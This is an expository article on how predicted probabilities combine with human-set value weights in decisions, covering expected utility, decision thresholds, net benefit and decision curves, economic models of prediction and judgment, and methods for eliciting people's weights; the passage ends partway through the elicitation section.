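# Human-set value weights and outcome feedback in decisions made with predictive models

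## How a probability and a set of weights produce a decision

A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability of an event, such as a patient having a disease or a borrower defaulting. Doctors, banks and courts use these estimates to make decisions, but a decision also depends on how much each possible outcome matters, which the estimate does not include. People supply this as value weights, which are numbers for how much one outcome or objective counts relative to another. People can state the weights directly, or an analyst can infer them from people's past choices.

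Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard rule for combining probabilities with weights. The mathematician John von Neumann, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the statistician Leonard Savage developed its modern form in the 1940s and 1950s. People working in medicine adopted the rule to decide when to treat a patient who may be ill, and people working in machine learning adopted it to handle problems where one kind of error is worse than the other. Outcome feedback, which is what people learn from the result of a decision, can show that the probabilities were off and can also make people reconsider the weights.

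### Expected utility

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, described a decision using states, acts and consequences. A state is a full description of whatever the person is unsure about. An act is one of the options, and a consequence is what happens to the person if they choose that act and a given state is true. Most later writers call acts "actions" and consequences "outcomes". In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first protects the other five but leaves a saucer to wash, and throwing it away may waste a good egg. The best choice depends on how much the cook minds washing up as well as on the probability that the egg is rotten.

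Suppose a man has a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. The state is whether he has cancer, and the action is to have a biopsy or skip it, so four outcomes are possible. He rates each outcome on a scale where 100 is the best. Each rating is a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, which lets him compare actions whose results are uncertain.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
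|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 70 (true positive) | 98 (false positive) |
| No biopsy | 50 (false negative) | 100 (true negative) |

A model estimates his risk of cancer at 15%. To get the expected utility of an action, he multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The biopsy comes to 0.15 × 70 + 0.85 × 98 = 93.8, and skipping it comes to 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 100 = 92.5, so he should have the biopsy. A second man, also at 15%, agrees with every number in the table except the 98 for an unnecessary biopsy, which he minds more and rates 95. His biopsy has an expected utility of 91.25, and skipping it is still 92.5, so he should skip it. Neither man is making a mistake. Savage thought that reasonable people with the same evidence and the same tastes might also hold different probabilities.

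People sometimes confuse a prediction with a recommendation. *Redeeming Data Science by Decision Modelling* (Agosta and Horton, 2023) describes sales teams whose software scored each customer's "propensity to close". Salespeople could not tell whether a high score meant that the sale would close without more effort or that it deserved more effort. The score was a probability, and the software did not represent the salesperson's options or the value of each.

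Utilities like 70 and 98 can be derived from a person's choices between gambles. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, used this method to answer economists' long-standing doubt that utility could be a number. For example, someone may prefer tea to coffee and coffee to milk. An interviewer can offer them either a cup of coffee or a glass that holds tea with some probability and milk otherwise, and vary the probability until they no longer care which they get. If that happens when the probability of tea is 80%, the utility of coffee is 80% of the way from that of milk to that of tea.

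The book shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. The person can rank any two prospects, and the ranking is transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Swapping in some chance of a better thing always improves a prospect, but a small enough chance of it never reverses an existing preference. It makes no difference to the person whether chance operates in one step or in two. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that a real person may be unable to rank some pairs, and that the axioms exclude anyone who enjoys gambling for its own sake.

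Expected utility also gives a standard for judging decisions afterwards. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a good forecast of rain decided correctly on the information available, even if it doesn't rain. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use this example to argue that researchers should score people against the best choice they could have made, which requires telling participants what counts as a good result. Of 39 studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one condition.

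### The threshold for acting

In each column of the biopsy table, only the gap between the two entries affects the choice. For the first man, missing a cancer is 70 − 50 = 20 points worse than finding it, and a needless biopsy is 100 − 98 = 2 points worse than leaving well alone. Call these costs C_FN, for the false negative or missed case, and C_FP, for the false positive or false alarm. If the probability of disease is p, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it goes wrong only when the person is healthy. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when

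(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, p*. If r is the cost ratio C_FN/C_FP, then p* = 1/(1 + r). The first man has a cost ratio of 10, so his threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The second has a ratio of 4 and a threshold of 20%. Both men have a risk of 15%, which lies between the two thresholds. A ratio of 99 gives a threshold of 1%, and equal costs give 50%, the cut-off that many classifiers use by default.

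The threshold can also vary from case to case. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the formula for machine learning and pointed out that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

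Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for this situation. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and order the test if it is between them. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's effects.

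To see the effect, suppose that leaving an ill patient untreated costs 10, treating a healthy one costs 1, and the test itself costs 0.1. The test detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. Testing, and treating whoever tests positive, then has a net gain over doing nothing of

0.9 × 10 × p − 0.2 × 1 × (1 − p) − 0.1,

which turns positive at a probability of about 3%. Treating without a test becomes the better course at about 39%. Without the test the doctor would have had a single cut-off at 1/11. With it there is a wide band of probabilities where the best thing to do is find out more.

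### Why the scale does not matter

The order of the actions does not depend on setting the top of the scale at 100. If every utility U becomes aU + b, with a positive, every expected utility changes in the same way, so the order stays the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this with the early history of temperature, when physicists had thermometers but no absolute zero, and the zero point and the size of a degree were conventions.

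When there are only two actions, the table can be changed further without affecting the decision. Adding a constant to one column adds the same amount to the expected utility of both actions, so the choice between them stays the same. This is why analysts can set the cost of a correct decision to zero. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) converts a table that gives 4 points for a true positive, 1 for a true negative and nothing for errors into one that subtracts 4 points for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. Both tables produce the same decisions. Elkan observed that a two-by-two table has only one degree of freedom that affects the decision, which is the cost ratio.

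Each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so a 70 from one patient can't be compared with a 70 from another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that their theory does not cover comparisons between people. A hospital that sets one cost ratio for all its patients is therefore adding its own judgement, because the ratio can't be derived from the patients' utilities alone.

Elkan criticised the cost table that came with a widely used set of German credit data. It charged 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank's cash unchanged, whoever the applicant is, so both entries for refusal should be equal. With one customer of each of the four kinds, the bank gains 1 and loses 5, for a net −4. Four repaid loans would bring in +4. The true difference is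 8, but the cost table makes it 6. The mistake doesn't affect the decision about any single applicant, because it only adds a constant to the column for good customers, and the bank should refuse once the probability of default passes 1/6 under either version. It does distort comparisons between groups with different shares of good customers.

### Several objectives

Often people find it easier to score an outcome on separate objectives and then add up the scores:

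U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is the score on one objective and each w is its weight. *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* describes a choice of this kind that surgeons make before a prostate operation. The cancer may have spread to the seminal vesicles, a pair of glands behind the bladder, but nobody can confirm this until afterwards. Removing the glands lowers the risk of the cancer coming back, while sparing their tips helps preserve continence. Suppose that for one patient removal would lower the chance of recurrence from 12% to 8% and raise the chance of lasting incontinence from 5% to 15%. Removal is then the better choice if recurrence counts more than 2.5 times as much as incontinence, because it lowers the first risk by 4 percentage points and raises the second by 10. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so doubling both would not change the decision.

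The right size for a weight depends on the unit of the score it multiplies. If a health service switches from recording waiting times in days to recording them in weeks, the weight on waiting has to be multiplied by seven. Adding the weighted scores assumes that the value of improving on one objective does not depend on the scores for the others. If a patient could live with either recurrence or incontinence but would find having both far worse than the two harms added together, the combination needs a separate utility.

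Agosta and Horton call this trade-off between competing outcomes perhaps the hardest part of building a value model. In their example, a hospital can keep patients longer to be sure they are cured, but it may run out of beds. They recommend including even factors that nobody can measure accurately. That seems right, because leaving a factor out gives it a weight of zero.

### How good the probabilities are

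The threshold formula uses p as the true risk, so it needs a well-calibrated model, meaning that about 10 in 100 people given a 10% risk turn out to be ill. Suppose a model doubles every small risk. A doctor who applies a threshold of 1/11 to its output will treat patients whose true risk is as low as 1/22. The poor calibration has the same effect as changing the weights without telling anyone, so that a missed illness counts 21 times as much as an unnecessary treatment instead of 10 times.

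Discrimination is how well a model ranks true cases above others, whatever the threshold. A model that doubles every risk still ranks the patients in the right order. Discrimination is usually shown with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw it, an analyst lowers the threshold from 1 to 0 and at each step plots the true positive rate (the share of ill people the model flags) against the false positive rate (the share of healthy people it flags). The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues, 2010) reviews the AUC among the traditional measures.

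Someone must still choose a point on the curve, and that choice depends on the weights. Agosta and Horton draw lines across the ROC plot that join points of equal utility. The best operating point is where the highest such line touches the curve. The slope of the lines is the number of healthy people per ill person, multiplied by C_FP/C_FN. In their factory example, only 2% of widgets are good; selling a good one earns 50 and selling a bad one loses 70. With 49 bad widgets for every good one, the slope is 49 × 70/50, or nearly 69, so a model is profitable only if its curve rises almost vertically from the origin. The two models they tried barely met this condition.

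Calibration and discrimination can also favor different models. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers and colleagues, 2023) describes two models that predict the result of a prostate biopsy. One had a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A clinician cannot tell from those facts whether the better ranking makes up for the distorted probabilities.

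### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure that answers this kind of question. Let n be the number of people, TP the number of true positives and FP the number of false positives. Then

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p*/(1 − p*).

Each true positive counts as 1, and each false positive subtracts p*/(1 − p*), the odds at the threshold. By the threshold formula, these odds equal C_FP/C_FN. If a false negative is weighted ten times as heavily as a false positive, ten false positives cancel one true positive.

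In a group of 1,000 people, 100 are ill. Rule A correctly flags 90 of them and raises 210 false alarms, while rule B correctly flags 70 and raises 50. If missing one ill person counts as much as 10 false alarms, rule A has a net benefit of 0.09 − 0.21/10 = 0.069 and rule B has 0.07 − 0.05/10 = 0.065, so rule A is better. If the two errors count equally, rule A's net benefit falls to −0.12 and rule B's to 0.02, so rule B is better.

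| Cost ratio | Treat everyone | Rule A | Rule B | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0 |
| 10:1 | 0.010 | 0.069 | 0.065 | 0 |
| 1:1 | −0.800 | −0.120 | 0.020 | 0 |

Treating everyone and treating no one belong in the comparison because they need no model. When a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to treat all 1,000 rather than use either model-based rule.

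A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, drew one for 740 men who had biopsies after a raised PSA, 192 of whom had cancer. Their model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man at thresholds from about 10%, and a higher net benefit than biopsying none at thresholds up to about 90%. At a threshold of 15%, the model's net benefit was 0.159. Biopsying everyone works out at about 0.129, so using the model was equivalent to finding three more cancers per 100 men with no more needless biopsies.

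Whether this is a reason to use the model depends on men's actual thresholds. The paper takes 10% to 40% as plausible, since a man who would accept a biopsy only once his risk reached 50% would be treating an unnecessary biopsy as equally bad as a missed cancer. *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* uses the same range and defends its lower end on the grounds that the researchers would be surprised if any man chose a biopsy at a risk below 10%. These limits are informed guesses about other people's values, but their exact values hardly matter because the model keeps its lead across the whole range.

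It is tempting to look for a measure that does without weights. Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, seems to be one. Rule A is correct 780 times in 1,000 and rule B 920 times, while treating no one is correct 900 times. That is the order of net benefit at a ratio of 1:1, because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, work out the weights inside several popular measures, using regret, the expected cost of a classifier's errors compared with perfect prediction:

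- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). It equals the average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with every threshold counting equally.
- Log loss, another common score for probabilities, averages regret too but gives extreme thresholds more influence.
- For a calibrated model, AUC corresponds to an average in which the model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. Two models can therefore get AUCs that rest on different weights.

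Ignoring all this is common. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, where more than half the papers that evaluated such classifiers used it.

Weights aren't needed to choose between two rules when one makes fewer errors of both kinds. For example, a rule that caught 92 of the ill people with 180 false alarms would be better than rule A at any cost ratio. Similarly, Millard and colleagues note that if one model's ROC curve, with its dents smoothed out, lies on or above another's everywhere, the first model's best achievable cost is no higher than the second's at any cost ratio. If the curves cross, someone has to say how bad each kind of error is.

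### The objection to a fixed cost ratio

Critics of net benefit object that nobody knows the relative harm of false positives and false negatives when choosing a model. Patients differ, the available treatment may change, and net benefit at one threshold reflects only one set of preferences. Flores and colleagues make this objection and favour measures that average over many thresholds, such as the Brier score. Melissa Assel and colleagues had argued against such averaging in 2017 because the full range includes thresholds no clinician would accept. For instance, a 90% threshold would be appropriate only if an unnecessary biopsy were nine times as bad as a missed cancer.

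Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and respond with a version of the Brier score that averages only over a plausible interval, such as 5% to 20%. Averaging net benefit is less safe because net benefit always values a true positive at 1 and lets the weight on a false positive vary, so its unit changes from one threshold to the next. Millard and colleagues show that net benefit and the loss behind the Brier score always pick the same model at any single threshold, but comparing or averaging either one across thresholds requires further assumptions about how the weights on errors change.

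One rarely needs the exact ratio. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, recommends that people who cannot agree on a utility function try a whole class of them and see what changes. For the 1,000 people above, treating everyone is best if a missed case is more than 69 times as bad as a false alarm. Rule A is best for ratios between 8 and 69, rule B is best between about 0.7 and 8, and treating no one is best below that. A committee divided between ratios of 15 and 40 does not need to settle the disagreement, because rule A is best at both. If some members say 5 and others say 12, the choice between A and B depends on a real difference in values, which a more precise estimate of how each rule performs will not remove.

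## What it costs to work out the payoffs, and when prediction makes that work more valuable

People often don't know how good each outcome would be for them, and finding out takes effort. The examples so far have left this out. Someone considering an operation may never have thought about what life would be like afterwards. A bank may not know what it loses in the long run when it blocks an honest customer's card. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, built an economic model of this work, which they call judgment. In their model, a decision-maker uses prediction to learn which state is true, and judgment to work out the payoff (the economists' word for utility) of each action in that state. The economists wanted to know whether better predictions from AI would make human judgment more or less valuable.

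### A decision with unknown payoffs

The model has two states and two actions. The safe action has a known payoff S in both states. The risky action has a payoff of either R or r in each state, with R > S > r, and the decision-maker does not know which. For each state separately, the risky action's payoff is R with probability v. State 1 occurs with probability μ.

For example, suppose a woman's knee pain has two possible causes, and the first has a probability of 0.6 (μ). Physiotherapy is worth 7 (S) to her whatever the cause. Surgery would leave her with one of two mixes of pain relief and stiffness, depending on the cause, and she hasn't worked out how she would feel about either. Each mix has a 50% chance (v) of suiting her, which would make surgery worth 10 (R). Otherwise surgery is worth 0 (r). A scan that identifies the cause is the prediction, and thinking through how she would live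 with each mix is the judgment.

Without a scan or a judgment of whether each result would suit her, surgery is worth 5 on average, so she chooses physiotherapy and gets 7. A perfect scan alone doesn't help, because surgery is still worth 5 on average once she knows the cause. Suppose instead that she has no scan but can judge both results without effort. There is a 25% chance that both would suit her, in which case she has surgery and gets 10. If only one would suit her, surgery is worth 6 or 4 on average, so she chooses physiotherapy. Her expected payoff is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75. If she also has the scan, she chooses surgery whenever the result for the actual cause would suit her, and her expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5.

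Judgment usually has a cost, which the model represents as delay. In each period, say a week, she reaches a conclusion about one result with probability λ. If she fails, she can try again the next week, but a week's delay multiplies the value of whatever she eventually chooses by δ, which is less than 1. Adding up the chances of success in the first week, the second week and so on, the share of the payoff that survives the delay is

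L = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ).

L is close to 1 when judgment is easy. After a scan, thinking it over is worth 8.5 × L and choosing physiotherapy immediately is worth 7, so thinking it over is worthwhile only if L is at least 7/8.5, or about 0.82. To reach that threshold, she needs at least a 32% chance of reaching a conclusion each week if each week's delay reduces the value by 10%, or about a 4.5% chance if it reduces the value by 1%.

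### Complements and substitutes

Without a scan, she has to decide how many of the possible results to think about. She should start with the one for the likelier cause. If it would not suit her, she should stop and choose physiotherapy, because surgery could then be worth at most 4 on average. If it would suit her, she has two options:

- She can have surgery straight away and take her chances with the second cause. Surgery is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so the whole plan is worth L × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7) = 7.5L. This beats immediate physiotherapy once L passes 0.933.
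- She can think about the second result too, and have surgery only if both would suit her. This plan is worth 4.25L² + 3.5L, and it becomes the best one once L passes 0.941.

| Ease of judgment (L) | Payoff without scan | Payoff with scan | Gain from scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.94 | 7.05 | 7.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.96 | 7.28 | 8.16 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 7.75 | 8.50 | 0.75 |

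The gain from the scan rises as judgment gets easier, up to L = 0.941, and then falls. This is the chapter's Proposition 2, which says that prediction and judgment are complements below that point (more of one raises the value of the other) and substitutes above it. When judgment is easy, a patient without a scan thinks through both results, so any improvement in her thinking helps her twice, whereas with a scan she has only one result to think about.

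Agrawal and colleagues write in their introduction and conclusion that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult, which sounds like the opposite. Their statement does fit the top row of the table, where judgment is so slow that she never uses it and the scan is worthless. In this example, prediction and judgment are strictly complements only when L is between 0.82 and 0.94.

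*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), used "complement" in a different sense. It compared the value of prediction to someone with judgment with its value to someone with none. By that test, prediction and judgment are complements even when judgment takes no effort, because the scan is worth 0.75 with judgment and nothing without it. The marginal version matters more to someone deciding whether to invest in better judgment, though its answer is less simple.

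These results also depend on her having no idea in advance which cause would make surgery worthwhile. Suppose she is 90% sure that surgery would be worthwhile if the first cause is the true one, and 90% sure that it wouldn't be if the second is. The scan alone then raises her payoff from 7 to 8.2. Adding free judgment raises it by only 0.54 more, compared with 1.5 when she had no idea.

In many real decisions, better prediction reduces the need to work out the payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues introduce judgment with the example of card fraud, where a bank already knows that it should approve a legitimate payment and refuse a fraudulent one. It needs to know how bad each error is only because it can't be sure which kind of payment it has. With a perfect fraud detector it wouldn't need to know, so here better prediction replaces judgment. Similarly, the two men with biopsy thresholds of 9% and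 20% disagree only when the predicted risk falls between those figures, so a model that put fewer men in that range would leave fewer decisions that depended on their values. Agrawal and colleagues' formal model describes a different problem, in which people wouldn't know what they wanted even if they knew the facts.

### Good news and bad news

The type of judgment matters too. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) reused the draft's title, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, for a later paper with a different model. In it, they assumed that people know the usual payoffs but may discover something that changes them. Suppose that two states are equally likely and that the risky action normally pays 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, while the safe action pays 7. Sometimes a hidden opportunity raises the 10 to 16, and sometimes a hidden cost lowers it to 4.

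Without a prediction, the safe action is the default, and only spotting the opportunity changes the decision, because the risky action is then worth 8 on average. Once a prediction shows that the state is good, the risky action becomes the default, and only spotting the cost makes a difference, saving 7 − 4 = 3. Better prediction therefore makes people who notice hidden costs more valuable and people who notice hidden opportunities less so. For someone equally good at both, prediction and judgment are complements only if the downside of the risky action, S − r (7 here), is more than twice the upside, R − S (3 here).

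The two versions differ on what kind of prediction best suits someone with good judgment. In the 2017 draft, Agrawal and colleagues concluded that better judgment favours accurate predictions over frequent ones, because a person who judges well can manage without a prediction. In 2018, they found that being better at spotting hidden costs can favour frequent but less reliable predictions, because the person will catch some of the mistakes. A company designing a forecasting tool would need to know what its users are good at judging before relying on either result.

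### Many states and automation

Most decisions involve more than two states. Suppose the knee pain has ten equally likely causes, L is 0.9, and the scan can identify four of the causes. When the scan identifies the cause, the patient thinks about that result and expects 0.9 × 8.5 = 7.65. When it doesn't, she chooses physiotherapy and gets 7. Her average is 7.26, and making judgment effortless would add 0.34. If the scan could identify eight causes, it would add 0.68. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a predictor that covers more states makes judgment more valuable. If the number of states grows and the predictor doesn't improve, prediction and judgment both become less valuable, because people choose the default more often.

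The chapter suggests that people may be left with decisions in states that are predictable but not common enough for anyone to have settled the best action in advance, rather than with complex tasks in general. Engineers can program actions for the other states, because in common ones someone has usually worked out the best action already, and in rare ones that nobody can predict, the best anyone can do is follow a default. Better prediction adds to the cases left for people, though it also gives engineers more examples of human judgment to study and perhaps program. The economists present this as speculation and don't claim to know whether the work left for people would grow or shrink.

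Their main example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said it was no longer worth training radiologists. Agrawal and colleagues replied that when a program reports a 33.3% chance of a malignant tumour, someone still has to decide what a biopsy would be worth if the mass is malignant and what it would be worth if the mass is benign. They left open whether that person should be a radiologist. In a recent interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb said there are still plenty of radiologists. That is evidence against Hinton's forecast but only weak evidence for Agrawal and colleagues' model, since radiologists may have kept their jobs for many other reasons.

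People may also hand over decisions that they would make better themselves. In their 2018 model of hidden costs, Agrawal and colleagues assumed that people judge less well when they monitor more kinds of decision. In the model, a person does best by monitoring the kinds where judgment matters most and leaving the rest to the machine's prediction, including some decisions the person would have improved. If high-stakes decisions become more common, the person should monitor fewer kinds more closely.

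### When people remember what they learn

The chapter assumes that knowledge of the payoffs disappears after each decision. That assumption may fit a knee operation, which few people have twice, but a bank that has worked out the cost of annoying a customer can reuse the figure. The 2017 draft relaxes the assumption, and *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) develops the result. In this version, a prediction identifies the state, and the decision-maker learns the risky action's payoff in that state with probability λ. If they learn it, they remember it.

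The knee numbers can also be applied to a decision that comes up every month, with two equally likely states. If the chance of learning is 20% each time and a month's delay reduces a payoff's value by 10%, the expected payoffs are equivalent to a steady 7.87 a month. In the original model the same figures give an L of 0.71, so judgment isn't worthwhile and the payoff stays at 7. Part of the difference comes from memory, and the rest comes from the person now taking the safe action while they learn instead of putting off the decision.

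In the long run, people who remember the payoffs they have learned may no longer need predictions. With v at 0.5, a quarter of people eventually learn that the risky action is better in both states and a quarter learn that the safe one is, so neither group needs to know the state again. The share who still need to know it is 2v(1 − v), which is never more than half. Prediction and judgment are complements while people are learning, but afterward many people can stop paying for predictions. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is why a company that charges for predictions by the month cannot capture their full value.

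The model assumes that people can learn only if a prediction tells them which state they are in. But they often find out the state afterwards, and then they could learn without the predictor. They could also experiment by trying the risky action. With these numbers, the first try in each state yields 5 on average, which is 2 less than the safe action's 7. Experimenting is worth a steady 7.86 a month, about the same as waiting to learn. If the bad payoff were −50 instead of 0, a first try would yield 27 less than the safe action on average, and sticking with the safe action would be better.

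### Whether machines can work out the payoffs

The 2017 draft mentions that an AI might experiment in this way and learn the payoffs without a human. The AI would still need some signal of how good each result was, and someone has to supply that signal or choose a measure of it. The 2019 chapter, by contrast, assumes that finding payoffs requires human understanding and "is not a prediction problem", because AI could not work out human utilities except through simple experiments in closed environments.

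Agrawal and colleagues had already qualified this in 2018. They pointed out that whenever a person overrules a machine because of a hidden cost, the machine gains an example to learn from, and with enough examples it could predict the person's judgment. They saw three obstacles: some events are too rare to learn from, some people will keep their data private, and workers may sabotage the training of a system meant to replace them. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb agreed that judgment is predictable in principle and added that people's tastes change.

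The assumption is therefore too strong as a claim about what machines can do, and analysts already infer people's weights from their past choices. But a prediction of what a patient wants is still correct only if it matches her own weights, so if she changes her mind about surgery, the prediction is wrong. Goldfarb similarly argued that organisations buying AI systems hand over some of the decisions about what matters when they choose a vendor, so they should work out their own goals before they talk to one.

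The economist Andrea Prat wrote a published response to the chapter, Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*. Prat thought that dropping the usual assumption of known payoffs was an important step, and expected AI to increase the demand for judgment. In Prat's example, a university uses AI to predict applicants' grades but does not know how admitting people with high grades affects its reputation and finances in the long run. Prat argued that analysing big data cannot answer this, and that the university would need theory or qualitative research. (Goldfarb, in the interview, remembered the comment as making the opposite point, that enough data would let a machine predict judgment.)

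Prat's example combines a question of fact with a question of value weights. The first is how graduates with high grades affect the university's finances, which is factual even if the answer takes decades to appear and the data are poor. The second is how much the university should care about its finances compared with its graduates' ethics, which Prat also mentions. In the model, both count as "judgment". Better data and methods could answer much of the first question without settling the second.

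Prat raised two further difficulties. A university can reward its admissions staff for recruiting students with high grades or for improving its reputation. Grades are easy to check but may have little to do with the university's real aims, while reputation is closer to those aims but hard to check. Applicants will also adapt to whatever the algorithm rewards, so the university has to work out how they will respond before it has any data on their responses.

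### When a tool makes people try less

In the 2019 model, the AI's predictions do not affect how hard anyone works on the prediction itself. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, dropped this assumption and divided judgment into two skills. Payoff judgment is the ability to choose the right action once the state is known, such as the right treatment for a diagnosis. Opportunity judgment is the ability to notice that something could be improved.

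In their medical example, a doctor's accuracy depends on skill and effort, and an AI tool adds to it. The doctor responds by putting in less effort. If accuracy still rises, the tool is worth more to doctors who are better at choosing treatments, so the tool and payoff judgment are complements. If the doctor cuts back so much that accuracy falls, better payoff judgment makes the tool worth less. If the doctor cuts back just enough to leave accuracy unchanged, the tool saves effort, and payoff judgment makes no difference to its value. In the model, opportunity judgment always makes the tool more valuable, because each improvement a person notices is another chance to use it.

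The 2025 paper also gives a reason why better tools might lead to less automation. To automate a task fully, someone has to specify the judgment in advance and so can't judge each case as it comes. If a better tool makes judging each case more valuable, more is lost by automating the task.

There is little evidence on this. Agrawal and colleagues know of few studies that measure these skills separately. The closest they cite is an experiment at a university debating competition, in which Roldán-Monés randomly gave some participants an AI tool. Weaker debaters improved in clarity, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects the skill of carrying out a task, which the tool replaces, and that the other scores reflect judgment, which it complements. The experiment did not measure judgment directly, so the stronger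 debaters may instead have been better at using the tool.

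## Asking people for their weights

The obvious way to find out someone's value weights is to ask them to rate each objective's importance, say from 1 to 10, but the ratings are hard to use. A person who rates safety 9 and cost 6 hasn't said how much they would spend for a given gain in safety, and a decision depends on that trade-off. Decision analysts have therefore developed several kinds of elicitation, meaning questions designed to reveal a person's weights, to try to measure this trade-off.

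### How the questions work

The standard gamble is the medical version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's question about tea and coffee. An interviewer might ask a man facing the prostate operation described earlier: "Would you rather live with incontinence for the rest of your life, or take a treatment that restores full health 90% of the time and otherwise kills you painlessly?" The interviewer varies the 90% until the man can't choose. If that happens at 95%, incontinence has a utility of 0.95 for him, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Suppose the same procedure gives 0.80 for a recurrence of the cancer. Compared with full health, incontinence is a loss of 0.05 and recurrence a loss of 0.20, so recurrence counts four times as much. That is above the cut-off of 2.5, so he should have the glands removed.

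A man's answers reflect his attitude to risk, which expected utility calculations require. But if he refuses any chance of death, he will give every condition, including incontinence, a utility of 1, even though he would rather be continent.

Swing weighting finds people's weights without asking them to choose between gambles. Suppose a woman is comparing flats with rents from $150 to $325, commutes from 7 to 25 miles, and between 0 and 20 break-ins a year. An analyst asks her to imagine a flat with the highest rent, the longest commute and the most break-ins, and to say which of the three she would change to its best level first. She gives that change 100 points and rates the other two against it. If ending the break-ins gets 100, the lowest rent 60 and the shortest commute 40, dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

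In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare the objectives themselves. Thomas Saaty published the method in 1977, and US officials used it to set priorities for donor lungs. A typical question is: "All else being equal, which matters more in deciding who gets an organ, medical urgency or distance from the donor, and how many times more?" Someone might say that urgency matters 3 times as much as distance, and distance twice as much as time on the list. Those answers imply that urgency matters 6 times as much as time on the list, but when the analyst asks, the person says 4. The method finds the weights that best fit all three answers, here about 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. Saaty's rule of thumb is to ask again if the answers conflict more than 10% as much as random answers would, and here the figure is about 2%.

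A discrete choice experiment presents whole options. For example: "Clinic A can see you in two weeks and is 40 miles away. Clinic B can see you in six weeks and is 5 miles away. Which do you choose?" Researchers put a set of such questions to many people and fit a statistical model, usually one in which the probability of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)).

If each week of waiting lowers utility by 0.2 and each mile by 0.02, a week counts as much as ten miles, and about 52% of people will choose clinic A. The model treats contradictory answers as random variation. Each person usually answers too few questions to determine their individual weights precisely, so the results tend to describe a group.

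Adaptive pairwise comparison also presents two whole options, but a computer picks each pair based on the previous answers. Someone who chose clinic A has accepted 35 extra miles to save four weeks, so a week is worth at least 8.75 miles to them. In the next pair, clinic A might be 70 miles away. If they switch to B, a week is worth at most 16.25 miles to them, and the computer can look for a pair that splits the remaining range.

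### Ranges, splits and contradictions

The woman's weight of 0.3 for rent applies to a swing of $175. If the cheapest and most expensive flats disappear and the range of rents halves, the swing is worth half as much to her. Its weight should then halve too, even though she values money the same as before. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 gives rent a weight of about 0.18.

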